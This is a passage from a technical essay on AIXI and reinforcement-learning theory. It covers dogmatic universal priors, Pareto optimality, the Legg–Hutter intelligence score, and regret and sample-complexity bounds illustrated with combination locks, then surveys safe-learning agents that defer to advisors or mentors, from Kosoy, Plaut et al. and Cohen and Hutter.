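Another response is to trust only conclusions that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as the established practice of algorithmic information theory and adopts it for its own predictions. No conclusion about AIXI's behaviour over a finite lifetime meets this standard. Leike and Hutter show that for every policy, some universal machine makes that policy's actions the only Bayes-optimal ones throughout that lifetime. This is true even of incomputable policies, because a finite table can list a policy's actions over a finite lifetime.

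A similar result holds for an infinite lifetime with discounting. For any computable policy π and any tolerance, there is a universal machine on which AIXI's value from the first step is within that tolerance of π's value in every environment. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the tolerance is 0.01. After 459 steps, less than 1% of the discount weight remains. There are finitely many histories of up to 459 steps, and V(π, ξ, h) is positive after each of them, so some positive ε is smaller than all these values. With that ε, the dogmatic prior makes AIXI copy π for 459 steps, and whatever AIXI does afterwards changes its value by less than 0.01.

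By definition, AIXI maximises expected value under a universal prior, but nearly every computable pattern of behaviour does too, given a suitable choice of the machine that defines the prior. We can therefore infer something about how AIXI behaves from its optimality only after we fix that machine.

### Pareto optimality

A policy is *Pareto optimal* for a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal in its class for every universal prior, whatever the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter then proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in that class, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

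The proof for deterministic policies is short. Suppose that a policy σ does at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere. Then at some point the two act differently while some discount weight remains. Let h be the shortest history that both policies can produce and after which they choose different actions, and let k be the step of that choice. Consider an environment that works like this:

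1. Up to step k, it produces the percepts in h, whatever the agent does.
2. If the agent takes π's action at step k, it gives a reward of 1 for ever.
3. If the agent takes any other action at step k, it gives a reward of 0 for ever.

Both policies reach step k with the same rewards. From then on, π collects all the remaining discount weight and σ collects none, so

value of π − value of σ = Γₖ/Γ₁ > 0

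For example, if the discount factor is 0.99 and π and σ first differ at step 100, π is ahead by 0.37. Any such lead contradicts the assumption that σ does at least as well as π everywhere.

The environment is computable even if π isn't, because the environment's program has to contain only the percepts in h and one action. Leike and Hutter call it a "buddy environment", since it rewards π and punishes σ. Agents that ignore all their observations or deliberately avoid reward also have buddy environments. Leike later extended the result to randomised policies, by rewarding an action that π takes with a higher probability than σ does. A buddy environment has only finitely many states, so every policy also has the property in much smaller classes of environments.

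Pareto optimality fails as a standard because, for almost any foolish behavior, the class contains an environment that rewards it. To say that one policy is better than another, we need to give some environments more weight than others, which again means choosing a prior.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a numerical measure of intelligence that does exactly this. They understood intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the version that Leike and Hutter use, the score of a policy π is its average value over the class, weighted by the prior:

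Υ(π) = the sum over all ν of w(ν) × V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

where the values are those at the start of life. The score lies strictly between 0 and 1. No policy reaches either end, because the class includes an environment that always gives 1 and another that always gives 0, and both have positive weight.

AIXI has the highest score because it is defined as the policy with the highest value in ξ. A counterpart that minimises expected reward in the same mixture has the lowest score. Neither policy is computable, but computable policies can score arbitrarily close to either one. A program could store either policy's actions for the first k steps in a table and act arbitrarily afterwards. If k is large enough, the later steps have almost no effect on the score.

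Dogmatic priors can be used to prove that AIXI may score near the minimum if its prior is based on a different universal machine from the one that measures its score, U. The proof starts with a computable policy whose score on U is just above the lowest possible, such as a table of the reward-minimiser's first 459 actions. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for that policy copies it over those steps, so AIXI's score on U is also close to the minimum. This agent is still an AIXI in the full sense, because its prior is universal.

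One can also keep the agent fixed and change the prior in the measure that scores it. Let a be the first action that some AIXI takes. Define an environment that gives reward 0 forever after a and reward 1 forever after any other first action, and give it 99% of the weight. By the mixing rule, the result is still a universal prior. This AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. With a suitable choice of universal machine, even a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

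A simplified version of the bandit, with two hypotheses, shows how the ranking reverses. The left arm gives a reward of 0.1 under both. The right arm gives 0.9 under the *ordinary* hypothesis, but under the *punishing* one, a single pull of it ends all reward.

| Policy | Score with 99% on the ordinary hypothesis | Score with 99% on the punishing hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull right | 0.891 | 0.009 |
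| Always pull left | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each policy is Bayes-optimal under one set of weights and worse under the other. Neither column measures how well the agents do in the actual bandit, because that depends on which hypothesis is true.

### How AIXI can be both the upper limit and near the bottom

*From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter and Legg wrote with twelve colleagues, treats AIXI as the end point of a continuum of intelligence measured by this score, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. That claim is correct because it uses the same universal machine for the agent and the score. AIXI can still score near the minimum when the score uses a different machine.

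How the scale ranks agents depends on the choice of machine. *From AGI to ASI* states, for example, that AIXI is guaranteed to overtake more specialised algorithms as a set of benchmarks widens towards the full score. This holds if the benchmarks are weighted by AIXI's own machine. A specialised algorithm could stay ahead if the same environments were weighted by another machine.

Whether policies' scores form a continuum also depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter describe a universal prior that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 for ever or 0 for ever. Under this prior, every deterministic policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

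*From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that the choice of machine may matter in practice. As a possible remedy, it proposes training an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data as possible from sources of interest, which would replace an arbitrary prior with one that reflects experience of the actual world. It also calls its use of the score "not literal". The score is meant to clarify what a very general agent would be, and a fixed but unspecified machine may be good enough for that.

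Others reject the weights themselves. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but not this appeal to simplicity. The bad priors add a difficulty for those who do accept the appeal, because the simplest hypothesis on the dogmatic machine may well be that departing from π brings eternal punishment.

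### Whether a bad prior is a defect of AIXI

Defenders of AIXI don't dispute the theorems, but they argue that the results are natural and no real obstacle to the theory, and that no general agent could do better. They give three reasons. First, a prior encodes knowledge, and how simple a concept is depends on the language used to express it, so the choice of machine can't be neutral. Second, AIXI refuses to explore only when it expects the experiment to lose more than it gains, which is reasonable. Third, AIXI still learns to predict correctly along its own course of action, so people can correct its misconceptions by supplying a suitable history of actions and percepts instead of leaving it to find out for itself.

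The first reason is sound, but accepting it means giving up part of what made AIXI attractive. In 2000, Hutter presented the model as the most intelligent *unbiased* agent possible. If the universal machine has to encode knowledge, someone must already have that knowledge. A prior can also encode a falsehood and be just as universal. The dogmatic prior, for example, satisfies every formal condition but contains no information about the world.

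The second reason is also right, within limits. An agent that gives a 99% probability to eternal punishment should not pull the right arm for a reward of 0.9. If the punishment were real, we would praise its caution. The theorem therefore doesn't show that AIXI reasons badly from its beliefs. But we would call such an agent competent only if its fear had good grounds, and the defence applies equally to an agent whose fear comes from the design of its machine.

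We can test the third reason on the bandit. Suppose an operator takes over once and pulls the right arm for the agent. AIXI conditions on the actions and percepts in its history, regardless of who chose the actions. The reward of 0.9 refutes ν, and the agent returns to the ordinary mixture ξ. The remedy therefore needs only one supplied observation to overcome the prior in the theorem.

Having an operator try both arms before the agent takes control no longer helps if the prior is changed slightly. Suppose the new environment copies ξ for the first 10,000 steps, whatever the agent does, and punishes the first pull of the right arm after that. It has the same weight as before, with ε = 0.01. The operator can try both arms thousands of times in those 10,000 steps, but the punishing environment gives the whole record the same probability as ξ does, so its weight is still 0.9901 at the end. When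 the operator hands over control, the agent has learned from ξ that the right arm has always given a reward of 0.9, but it still values the next pull of that arm at no more than 0.0099. It therefore pulls the left arm from then on. The change adds only the few bits needed to specify the number 10,000 to the machine's description.

An operator who supervised for one more step would have corrected this agent too, but for any supervision period fixed in advance, some universal prior has a dogma that starts just after it ends. A pure predictor doesn't have this problem. If it gave a 99% probability to a change after step 10,000, it would observe at the next step that nothing had changed, with a log loss of about 4.6 nats. The agent doesn't make this correction because it avoids the one action that would test its belief.

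Supplied data has another limit, whatever the value of ε. An operator can show that the right arm is harmless only by pulling it, and would not want to try an action that might really be catastrophic. In such cases the operator needs a trustworthy prior as much as the agent does.

None of this shows that AIXI would be dogmatic on an ordinary machine, such as one based on a common programming language. Environments that punish departures from a given policy exist on every universal machine, but they need not have much weight. If the shortest program for ν has 20 bits, its weight is about one in a million. As before, ν keeps this weight while the agent follows π, so it lowers the value of departing from π by at most about a millionth and could affect only choices that were almost tied. But this calculation covers only one environment, and the class contains infinitely many variants that punish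 different departures at different times. AIXI's behaviour depends on their combined weight.

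## Why learning can be slow even when every mistake can be undone

If a class without traps is learnable, the self-optimizing theorem guarantees that the Bayes-optimal agent learns it too, but doesn't establish how quickly. The regret bound in its proof contains the factor 1/w(μ), which is 2^K(μ) under AIXI's weights. For an environment of 100 bits, this factor is about 10^30, whereas a predictor's total excess loss in the same environment is at most 69 nats. Exponential regret is unavoidable in some harmless environments, so a better proof could not remove the exponential dependence in general.

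### A combination lock

One example is a lock whose code has n binary digits. The agent enters one digit per step. After n digits, the lock opens if the code is correct. Otherwise it clears the entry, and the agent can try again. An open lock gives a reward of 1 at every step until the agent closes it, and a shut lock gives no reward. A wrong code uses up n steps but has no lasting effect.

With n = 20, there are 1,048,576 codes. If they are equally likely, the agent tries about 524,000 of them on average, which takes about 10.5 million steps. An agent that knew the code would open the lock in 20 steps, so the regret is also about 10.5 million. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because each failed attempt rules out only one code, which at the start provides 1.4 millionths of a bit of information.

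The agent learns only whether a whole guess was right, as in the earlier problem of guessing one of 2^20 symbols. A predictor that watches someone else open the lock sees every digit, so it incurs only 20 bits of log loss on the code.

How long learning takes therefore depends more on the feedback than on the number of unknown bits. If the lock clicked after each correct digit and ignored each wrong one, the agent would make about 10 wrong guesses and open the lock in about 30 steps.

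### Locks under a universal prior

An agent with a universal prior can't dismiss such environments as improbable. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, explained why in a comment in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019). A short program template P, such as the rules of the lock, can be followed by any string of n bits, such as the code. This gives 2^n programs, each about |P| + n bits long, where |P| is the length of the template. Each program has a weight of about 2^−(|P|+n), so their total weight is about 2^−|P|, however large n is, apart from the few bits needed to specify n. If the template takes 20 bits, the locks with 1,000-bit codes have a total weight of nearly one in a million, although each has a weight of only 2^−1,020. Once the agent has seen the keypad, the total weight of the programs built from the template may approach 1.

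Regret compares the agent with one that already knows both the template and the string. Kosoy's comment concludes that any regret bound for such a prior must be very weak, even if the prior excludes every environment with a trap.

In *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, Kosoy made the argument more precise. One might hope for a regret bound of the order of

K^α × D^β × T^δ

with constants α, β and δ, where δ is less than 1. Here K is the complexity of the environment and T the number of steps. D is the *diameter*, the average time that the quickest route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. K measures how much there is to learn, and results for bandits made the hope reasonable, since their regret grows only with the square root of the prior's entropy.

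The lock rules out every bound of this form. Suppose n = 40 and T = 2^40, which is about 1.1 trillion steps. The agent has time to try only 2.5% of the codes, so its expected regret is nearly 1.1 trillion. If the template has 20 bits, then K is about 60, and the diameter is 79. With α = β = 1 and δ = 1/2, the formula gives 60 × 79 × 2^20, or about 5 billion. For other exponents and constant factors, the regret still exceeds the formula if the code is long enough, because over 2^n steps the regret grows like 2^n and the formula grows like 2^(δn) times a power of n.

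### How slowly the average loss falls

The locks still form a learnable class. For any particular lock, the agent eventually finds the code and loses nothing more, so its regret stays finite. But the time this takes has no upper limit across the class, and that determines how fast the agent's average regret can fall.

Suppose that the length of the code is printed on the lock and that length n has a probability of 1/(n(n+1)). These probabilities add up to 1, and the lengths from m upwards have a total probability of exactly 1/m. In T steps, the agent can try at most T/n codes out of 2^n. If n is at least log₂ T, this is at most a fraction 1/n of the codes, so the agent will almost certainly fail to open the lock in time. Such lengths have a total probability of about 1/log₂ T, and therefore

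average regret per step ≈ 1/log₂ T

for large T. No agent can do appreciably better, and trying the codes in order does about this well. The average loss is about 6.2% of the attainable reward after a million steps, 2.8% after a trillion and 1.4% after 10^24. A lifetime a million times longer only halves the loss.

AIXI's weights make learning even slower because they are larger for lengths with a short description. A code of 2^1,000 digits, for example, has far more weight than 1/(n(n+1)) would give it.

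An average over AIXI's whole class multiplies these losses by the template's weight, so for a 20-bit template, a loss of 2.8% becomes about 3 parts in 100 million. This one template adds very little immediate loss to the average, but it prevents the total from falling at the rates known for simpler problems. An agent that already knows it is facing a lock suffers the full loss.

### Rates for problems with more structure

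Bandits show how much faster learning can be when each action gives useful feedback. Let A be the number of arms. (The literature usually writes K, which here stands for complexity.) Suppose one arm gives Δ more reward on average than the others. Because the rewards are random, finding this arm takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls of each arm, or A/Δ² in total. The worst case for an agent with T steps is a gap that it can only just fail to detect in that time, which is about √(A/T). It then loses this amount at most steps, so its regret is of the order of

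√(AT)

With 10 arms and a million steps, this is about 3,200, or 0.3% per step.

In a Markov decision process, the agent also has to travel between states to test actions. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists two regret bounds that Jaksch and colleagues proved in 2010. With S states, A actions and diameter D, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of √(DSAT) over T steps. Their own algorithm, UCRL2, has a regret of at most the order of DS√(AT log(T/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. UCRL2 keeps a set of models that fit its observations and acts on the most favourable one. If that model overestimates the reward, the agent collects data that refute it by acting on it.

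The upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of at least √(DS). *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) conjectured that some algorithm attains the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019) claimed in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* that their algorithm UCRL-V does so. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) also gives a matching upper bound, but only for very large T. Even if D, S and A all equal 2, the bound applies only when T is more than 10^28 steps.

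These formulas leave out constants, which can matter more than the rate. Take a grid of 10 × 10 cells with four possible moves, so that S = 100, A = 4 and D = 18. After a million steps, √(DSAT) is about 85,000, or 8.5% per step. For UCRL2, *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives an explicit bound on the average regret per step over T steps:

34 × D × S × √(A × log(T/δ)/T)

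With δ = 0.05, the bound on loss per step falls below 1 only after about 450 billion steps. Until then it guarantees nothing, because no agent can lose more than 1 per step. An algorithm may learn such a grid much sooner than its worst-case bound guarantees.

If the Markov decision process stays fixed while T grows, regret can eventually grow as slowly as log T. According to *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), the analysis of UCRL2 gives a regret bound in which log T is multiplied by the number of state–action pairs, the number of states and D², then divided by the gap in average reward between the best policies and the rest. For the grid, with a gap of 0.01, this multiplier is about 1.3 billion.

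The lock is consistent with all of this. It is a Markov decision process whose state is the sequence of digits entered so far, so a 20-digit lock has about a million states. With D = 39 and A = 2, √(DSAT) falls below T only after about 82 million steps. The program for the lock is short, but the bound depends on the number of states, which doubles with each added digit.

These bounds also assume that the agent knows what the states are. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* considers an agent that has several candidate rules for turning its history into a state and must find one that works. If it tests them for E steps, its estimates are off by about 1/√E, and acting on those estimates for T steps loses about T/√E in reward. Including the testing steps, the total loss is about E + T/√E. This is smallest when E is about T^(2/3), which makes the regret about T^(2/3)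 as well. Later work extended this rate to countable sets of rules and improved it to √T for finite sets.

The table compares these rates by how far the average loss per step falls when the agent lives a million times longer.

| Problem | Growth of regret with T | Reduction in average loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | √T | 1,000-fold |
| Markov decision process with known states | √T, up to logarithms | About 1,000-fold |
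| Countable set of state representations | T^(2/3) | 100-fold |
| Locks of every length | T/log T | About twofold |

The number of possible representations is a serious obstacle for a general agent. Kosoy notes that a known regret bound for this setting grows with the number of representations, and she expects that number to be roughly doubly exponential for agents in the real world. For example, there are 2^1,024 ways to assign one of two states to each possible sequence of the last ten binary observations.

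### Learning among N arbitrary environments

The most general of these results assumes nothing about the environment's structure. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) considers an agent that knows only that the true environment is one of N candidates, each of which may depend on the whole history in any way. The paper counts the steps at which the agent's value is more than ε below the optimum, instead of measuring regret. The agent's *sample complexity* is an upper bound on this count that holds with high probability in every candidate environment.

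The MERL algorithm keeps a list of plausible environments. It finds the two that give the most different values for the same policy, considering only policies that are optimal for some environment on the list. If the values differ by more than ε/4, MERL follows that policy for one effective horizon and compares the reward it receives with both predictions. With a discount factor of 0.99, ε = 0.1 and values between 0 and 1, each test takes about 440 steps. MERL removes an environment from the list if its predictions are too far off over many tests. If the remaining environments all give similar values, MERL follows the optimal policy for the first one on the list.

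Histories never repeat, so MERL can't estimate the probability of each percept by counting. Instead, it compares total rewards with forecasts, which it can do even when every test starts from a new situation.

With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the sample complexity of MERL is of the order of

N/(ε²(1−γ)) × log²(N/(δε))

where γ is the discount factor and δ the failure probability. Lattimore and colleagues also constructed a class in which every algorithm needs on the order of N/(ε²(1−γ)) × log(1/δ) steps. One of N actions in that class is slightly better than the others, and trying one reveals nothing about the rest. No algorithm can therefore improve on MERL for every class by more than logarithmic factors.

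There are about 2^L possible programs of L bits, so each additional bit doubles the number of candidates. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the factor 1/(ε²(1−γ)) is 10,000. Even without its logarithmic factors, the bound is then about 10 million steps for 10 bits, 10 billion for 20 bits and 10^34 for 100 bits, and 100 bits encode only about a dozen characters of ordinary text.

This count is too high when the candidates share structure. For the class of Markov decision processes with S states, the number of separate candidates needed to cover the class grows exponentially with S. Yet the sample complexity grows no faster than S², because each observation about one state is evidence against many candidates at once. Only classes in which most tests eliminate few candidates, such as the locks, need close to N steps.

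Lattimore and colleagues extended their bound to some infinite classes. Two environments count as close if every policy has nearly the same value in both after every history. If N groups of close environments cover the class, the same bound holds with N as the number of groups. The locks do not fit into finitely many such groups. Once all but the last digit of one lock's code has been entered, entering the last digit opens that lock but not another, so a policy that enters it has very different values in the two. No agent has a finite sample complexity for the class of all computable environments.

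Like asymptotic optimality, sample complexity ignores traps, so the result for N environments holds even if the class contains them. The measure is flawed because, in some classes, an agent would minimise its number of poor steps by immediately entering a trap, where it can make no further mistakes. Lattimore and colleagues regard this as a failure of the criterion, not of their algorithm, which would not behave that way.

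### Changing the comparison

With the lock, too, the fault may lie in the standard rather than the agent. Nobody would call an agent unintelligent for failing to guess a random password on the first attempt, but each further attempt adds to its regret. In a comment, Kosoy proposes comparing the agent with one that knows the template but not the string.

A precise version needs a rule for dividing a program into these two parts. Kosoy takes this rule from algorithmic statistics, which separates the structure in an object from its random details. Consider all the ways to produce an object x by running a program Q on an input y, such that

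|Q| + |y| ≤ K(x) + c

where c is a small allowance. Together, Q and y are then almost as short as the shortest description of x. The length of the shortest such Q is the *sophistication* of x, and Kosoy calls that Q the *sophisticated core*. For a million random bits, Q only has to copy its input and y contains all million bits, so the sophistication is very low although K is about a million. For a lock with a random code, Q contains the rules of the lock and y contains the code.

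The proposal groups all environments with the same core and treats each group as a single hypothesis. All the 20-digit locks then become one environment with a random code. Even the best policy for this environment has to search for an average of 10.5 million steps, so an agent has no regret from searching efficiently, though it can still lose reward while it works out that it is facing a lock. The regret no longer includes the slow term of about 1/log T that came from unknown codes.

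Regrouping environments changes the agent's regret but not its beliefs or actions, as with the hidden coin toss that merged μ₁ and μ₂ into one environment. Merging the whole prior into a single group would give the Bayes-optimal agent zero regret, but that guarantee would be trivial.

The rule must not put every environment in one group. A universal machine can serve as Q, with the shortest program for x as the input y. If c is large enough to cover the length of the machine's description, every environment could then share this core. The version in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* requires Q to halt on every input, which rules out universal machines. It also suggests letting c grow with the logarithm of K(x), but leaves the best choice open.

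Writing P for the sophistication of the environment, Kosoy hopes for a regret bound of roughly

P^α × 2^(η(K − P)) × D^β × T^δ

where η is another constant and K − P is approximately the number of random bits. An environment with 1,000 bits of structure and a 20-digit code would then involve a power of 1,000 and a factor of 2^(20η), instead of a factor of 2^1,020. This would allow for exponentially long searches where they are unavoidable and still promise reasonably fast learning of everything else. In 2023, four years after the original comment, Kosoy still presented the bound as a research direction, without a proof.

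Related theorems measure the difficulty of a class without regrouping it. *Entropic Regret I* gives a regret bound for deterministic Markov decision processes that depends on the entropy of the prior. Its proof compares the reward lost in an episode with the information gained. Entropy alone can't determine how fast an agent learns. The code of a 20-digit binary lock has only 20 bits of entropy, but a failed attempt yields almost no information.

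*Dimensional regret without resets* proves a bound for environments without traps where nobody returns the agent to its starting point. The bound depends on "dimensions" of the class instead of the number of states and actions. Roughly, such a dimension counts how many observations can each still be surprising after all the others. For n-digit locks, it is about 2^n, since any untried code might be the right one. The bound therefore reflects how hard the lock is to open, and the agent is still compared with one that knows the code.

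## Assumptions under which stronger guarantees hold

No agent can learn both μ₁ and μ₂ by itself, because it has to choose between A and B before it has any evidence. Watching a knowledgeable person choose first can provide that evidence, and several researchers have used this to prove regret bounds in environments with traps. Others have made the agent more cautious, or have dropped the requirement that its class contain the true environment. Each of these changes gives up some of AIXI's generality to get a stronger guarantee.

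### An advisor who never enters a trap

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* lets the agent act itself or delegate the choice to an advisor at each step. The advisor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees the action and the resulting state.

The advisor must be what Kosoy calls "ε-sane", which means that in every state it never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run (Kosoy's definition of entering a trap) and has a probability above some fixed ε of taking an action that is optimal for a long-lived agent. An ε-sane advisor can still be bad at the task. In a bandit with four arms, for example, no arm is a trap, so an advisor who pulls arms at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/4.

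Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, so the advisor's choices are evidence about both. In μ₁, a sane advisor always takes A at the first step, and in μ₂ it always takes B. If the agent delegates that step, it loses no reward and finds out which environment it is in.

Kosoy's algorithm combines delegation with Thompson sampling. The agent plans its actions using a randomly drawn hypothesis, and it discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The advisor's choice is then informative, because the advisor would take the planned action with probability above ε under the drawn hypothesis and with probability zero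 under at least one other.

With a discount factor of γ, the agent loses at most a multiple of (1−γ)^(1/4) in value compared with following the best policy from the first step. With high probability, it delegates on the order of (1−γ)^(−1/4) times. Both the loss and the share of delegated steps therefore go to zero as the agent looks further ahead, but reducing the bound on the loss tenfold requires looking 10,000 times as far ahead.

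The multiple is also large, because it grows roughly as N^(3/2) with the number N of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound guarantees nothing until 1/(1−γ) exceeds about 28 million steps, ignoring a constant factor. Doubling N raises that threshold more than 64-fold, so the result is of little use for a class like AIXI's. The proof covers only finitely many Markov decision processes, each with finitely many states and actions.

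The condition on the advisor is demanding too. If the real advisor sometimes enters a trap, none of the agent's hypotheses describes the advisor correctly, and the bound no longer applies. An agent that saw the advisor enter a trap would even rule out the hypotheses that correctly identify that trap.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that never meets exactly the same situation twice. At each step the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability that it does not cause a catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes these payoffs.

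Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to go to zero as the agent's lifetime grows, and they require the agent to ask for help on a shrinking share of its steps. A low average risk is not enough, because an agent that runs a 1% risk at every step has a chance of about 2 × 10^−44 of surviving 10,000 steps.

To let the agent reuse advice, they assume *local generalization*. If the agent copies what the mentor would do for a different input, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. For instance, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. The assumption rules out the false sign on the last door in the earlier example. If the mentor was right to follow such signs at doors that looked the same, following the next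 one is almost as safe.

This assumption alone does not protect the agent. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps, its worst-case regret goes to 1, the highest possible value. They divide the range of inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and advice about one section gives the agent no information about the others.

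Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of those. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each adding an average risk of 1/40,000, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The positive result therefore also requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. With two actions, it is enough for the class to have a finite *Littlestone dimension* d, which means that a learner who is told the mentor's choice after every guess can keep its wrong guesses to at most d, however long it lives. A weaker condition on the class is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in a small region.

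Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this approach from survival to reward in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their environments are Markov decision processes that may have traps and infinitely many states. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have collected from the same starting point. If the mentor would have chosen A in μ₁ and the agent chooses B, the agent's regret is close to the whole lifetime T.

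At each step the agent predicts the mentor's action, then finds the nearest earlier state in which the mentor, when asked, took that action. If that state is further away than a threshold, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it acts on its prediction. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

The proof multiplies the number of wrong predictions by the most that each can cost. Let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving out logarithms and the complexity of the mentor's class, the agent asks about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions and makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong predictions. It sets the threshold at T^(−1/(n+1)), so a wrong prediction adds a risk of at most L times that distance. The total added risk is then about

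T^(1/(2n+2)) × L × T^(−1/(n+1)) = L × T^(−1/(2n+2))

which goes to zero. An irreversible mistake can lose at most the reward of all T steps, so the regret is at most about

T × L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) = L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The number of questions grows at the same rate. With one dimension, an agent that lives a million times longer reduces its average loss per step about 32-fold. With ten dimensions, the reduction is less than twofold, slightly worse than for the locks of every length, and the agent would ask about 530,000 questions in its first million steps if constants are ignored.

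Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, and nobody knows how to do that. It also has to observe the state fully and know the class that contains the mentor's policy. They suggest that starting the agent with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

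The agent is guaranteed only to perform at the mentor's level. Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor, because it knows the rewards and needs the advisor only to identify safe actions. The agent of Plaut and colleagues learns from the mentor's answers alone, so its guarantee is weak if the mentor earns little reward.

### Planning for the worst plausible environment

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows a much wider class of environments. Its agent can use any countable class that contains the true environment, including one as large as AIXI's, and does not need states to recur. The tradeoff is that the agent no longer aims to maximise expected reward under its beliefs.

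The agent lists environments in decreasing order of posterior weight until their total weight exceeds a chosen level β. A policy's *pessimistic value* is its lowest value in any of the listed environments, and the agent prefers the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

Suppose the left arm of a bandit always gives 0.5. Under a harmless hypothesis with a weight of 0.99, the right arm always gives 0.9. Under a deadly hypothesis with a weight of 0.01, a single pull of the right arm ends all reward. A long-lived Bayes-optimal agent pulls the right arm, because its expected value is 0.891. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 also pulls it, because the harmless hypothesis has more than 95% of the weight. With β = 0.995, the agent must also consider the deadly hypothesis, so the right arm's pessimistic value is zero and the agent prefers the left arm.

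An agent this cautious might never find out that the right arm is harmless, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates the value that mentor model would achieve in that environment. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a pessimistic value of zero.

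In the bandit, the agent may sample the harmless hypothesis along with the hypothesis that the mentor always pulls the right arm. The difference in value is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent defers in a fifth of such cases. If the mentor pulls the right arm and receives 0.9, this refutes the deadly hypothesis, and the agent can pull that arm itself. If the mentor keeps pulling the left arm, the agent learns this and has less and less reason to defer.

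Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the value of the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor goes to zero. They give no convergence rates, and the only finite performance bounds they know of for such general classes are for on-policy prediction. Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee does not count losses from earlier mistakes.

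Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened before. Let μ_E be an environment that behaves like the true environment μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The agent avoids E as long as μ_E stays on its list. The dogmatic prior relied on a similar threat, but here the threat is useful.

Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to every percept, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The weight of μ can fall if the percepts are misleading, but it rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its prior value, for example, is at most 1%. This leads to the bound

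probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1−β)/w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E. The mentor may still cause E, and once E has happened the theorem no longer restrains the agent.

The designers do not have to define E or know that it would be bad, as long as the class of environments contains μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every environment that a program can simulate within certain time and memory limits, and by considering only events that a program can detect within related limits.

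The required β may be extremely close to 1. Suppose μ has weight 2^−100 and describing E takes another 10 bits, so μ_E has weight about 2^−110. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, 1 − β has to be less than 10^−35. The agent's list would then include a vast number of far-fetched environments. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first and using the resulting posterior as the agent's prior. If this raised the weight of μ to 1/2, a β of about 0.999995 would be enough.

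The same mechanism discourages beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. It cannot prevent every new event, because each step produces a new history. For any given β, the theorem protects only against events simple enough for μ_E to have a noticeable weight.

Still, a pessimistic agent does more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent takes the better action more than half of the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. The agent only has to match its mentor, so unlike an asymptotically optimal agent, it does not have to try every dangerous action.

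### Learning laws instead of whole environments

Both Kosoy's agent and the pessimistic agent need the true environment to be among their hypotheses. An agent with limited memory cannot hold a complete model of a world larger than itself.

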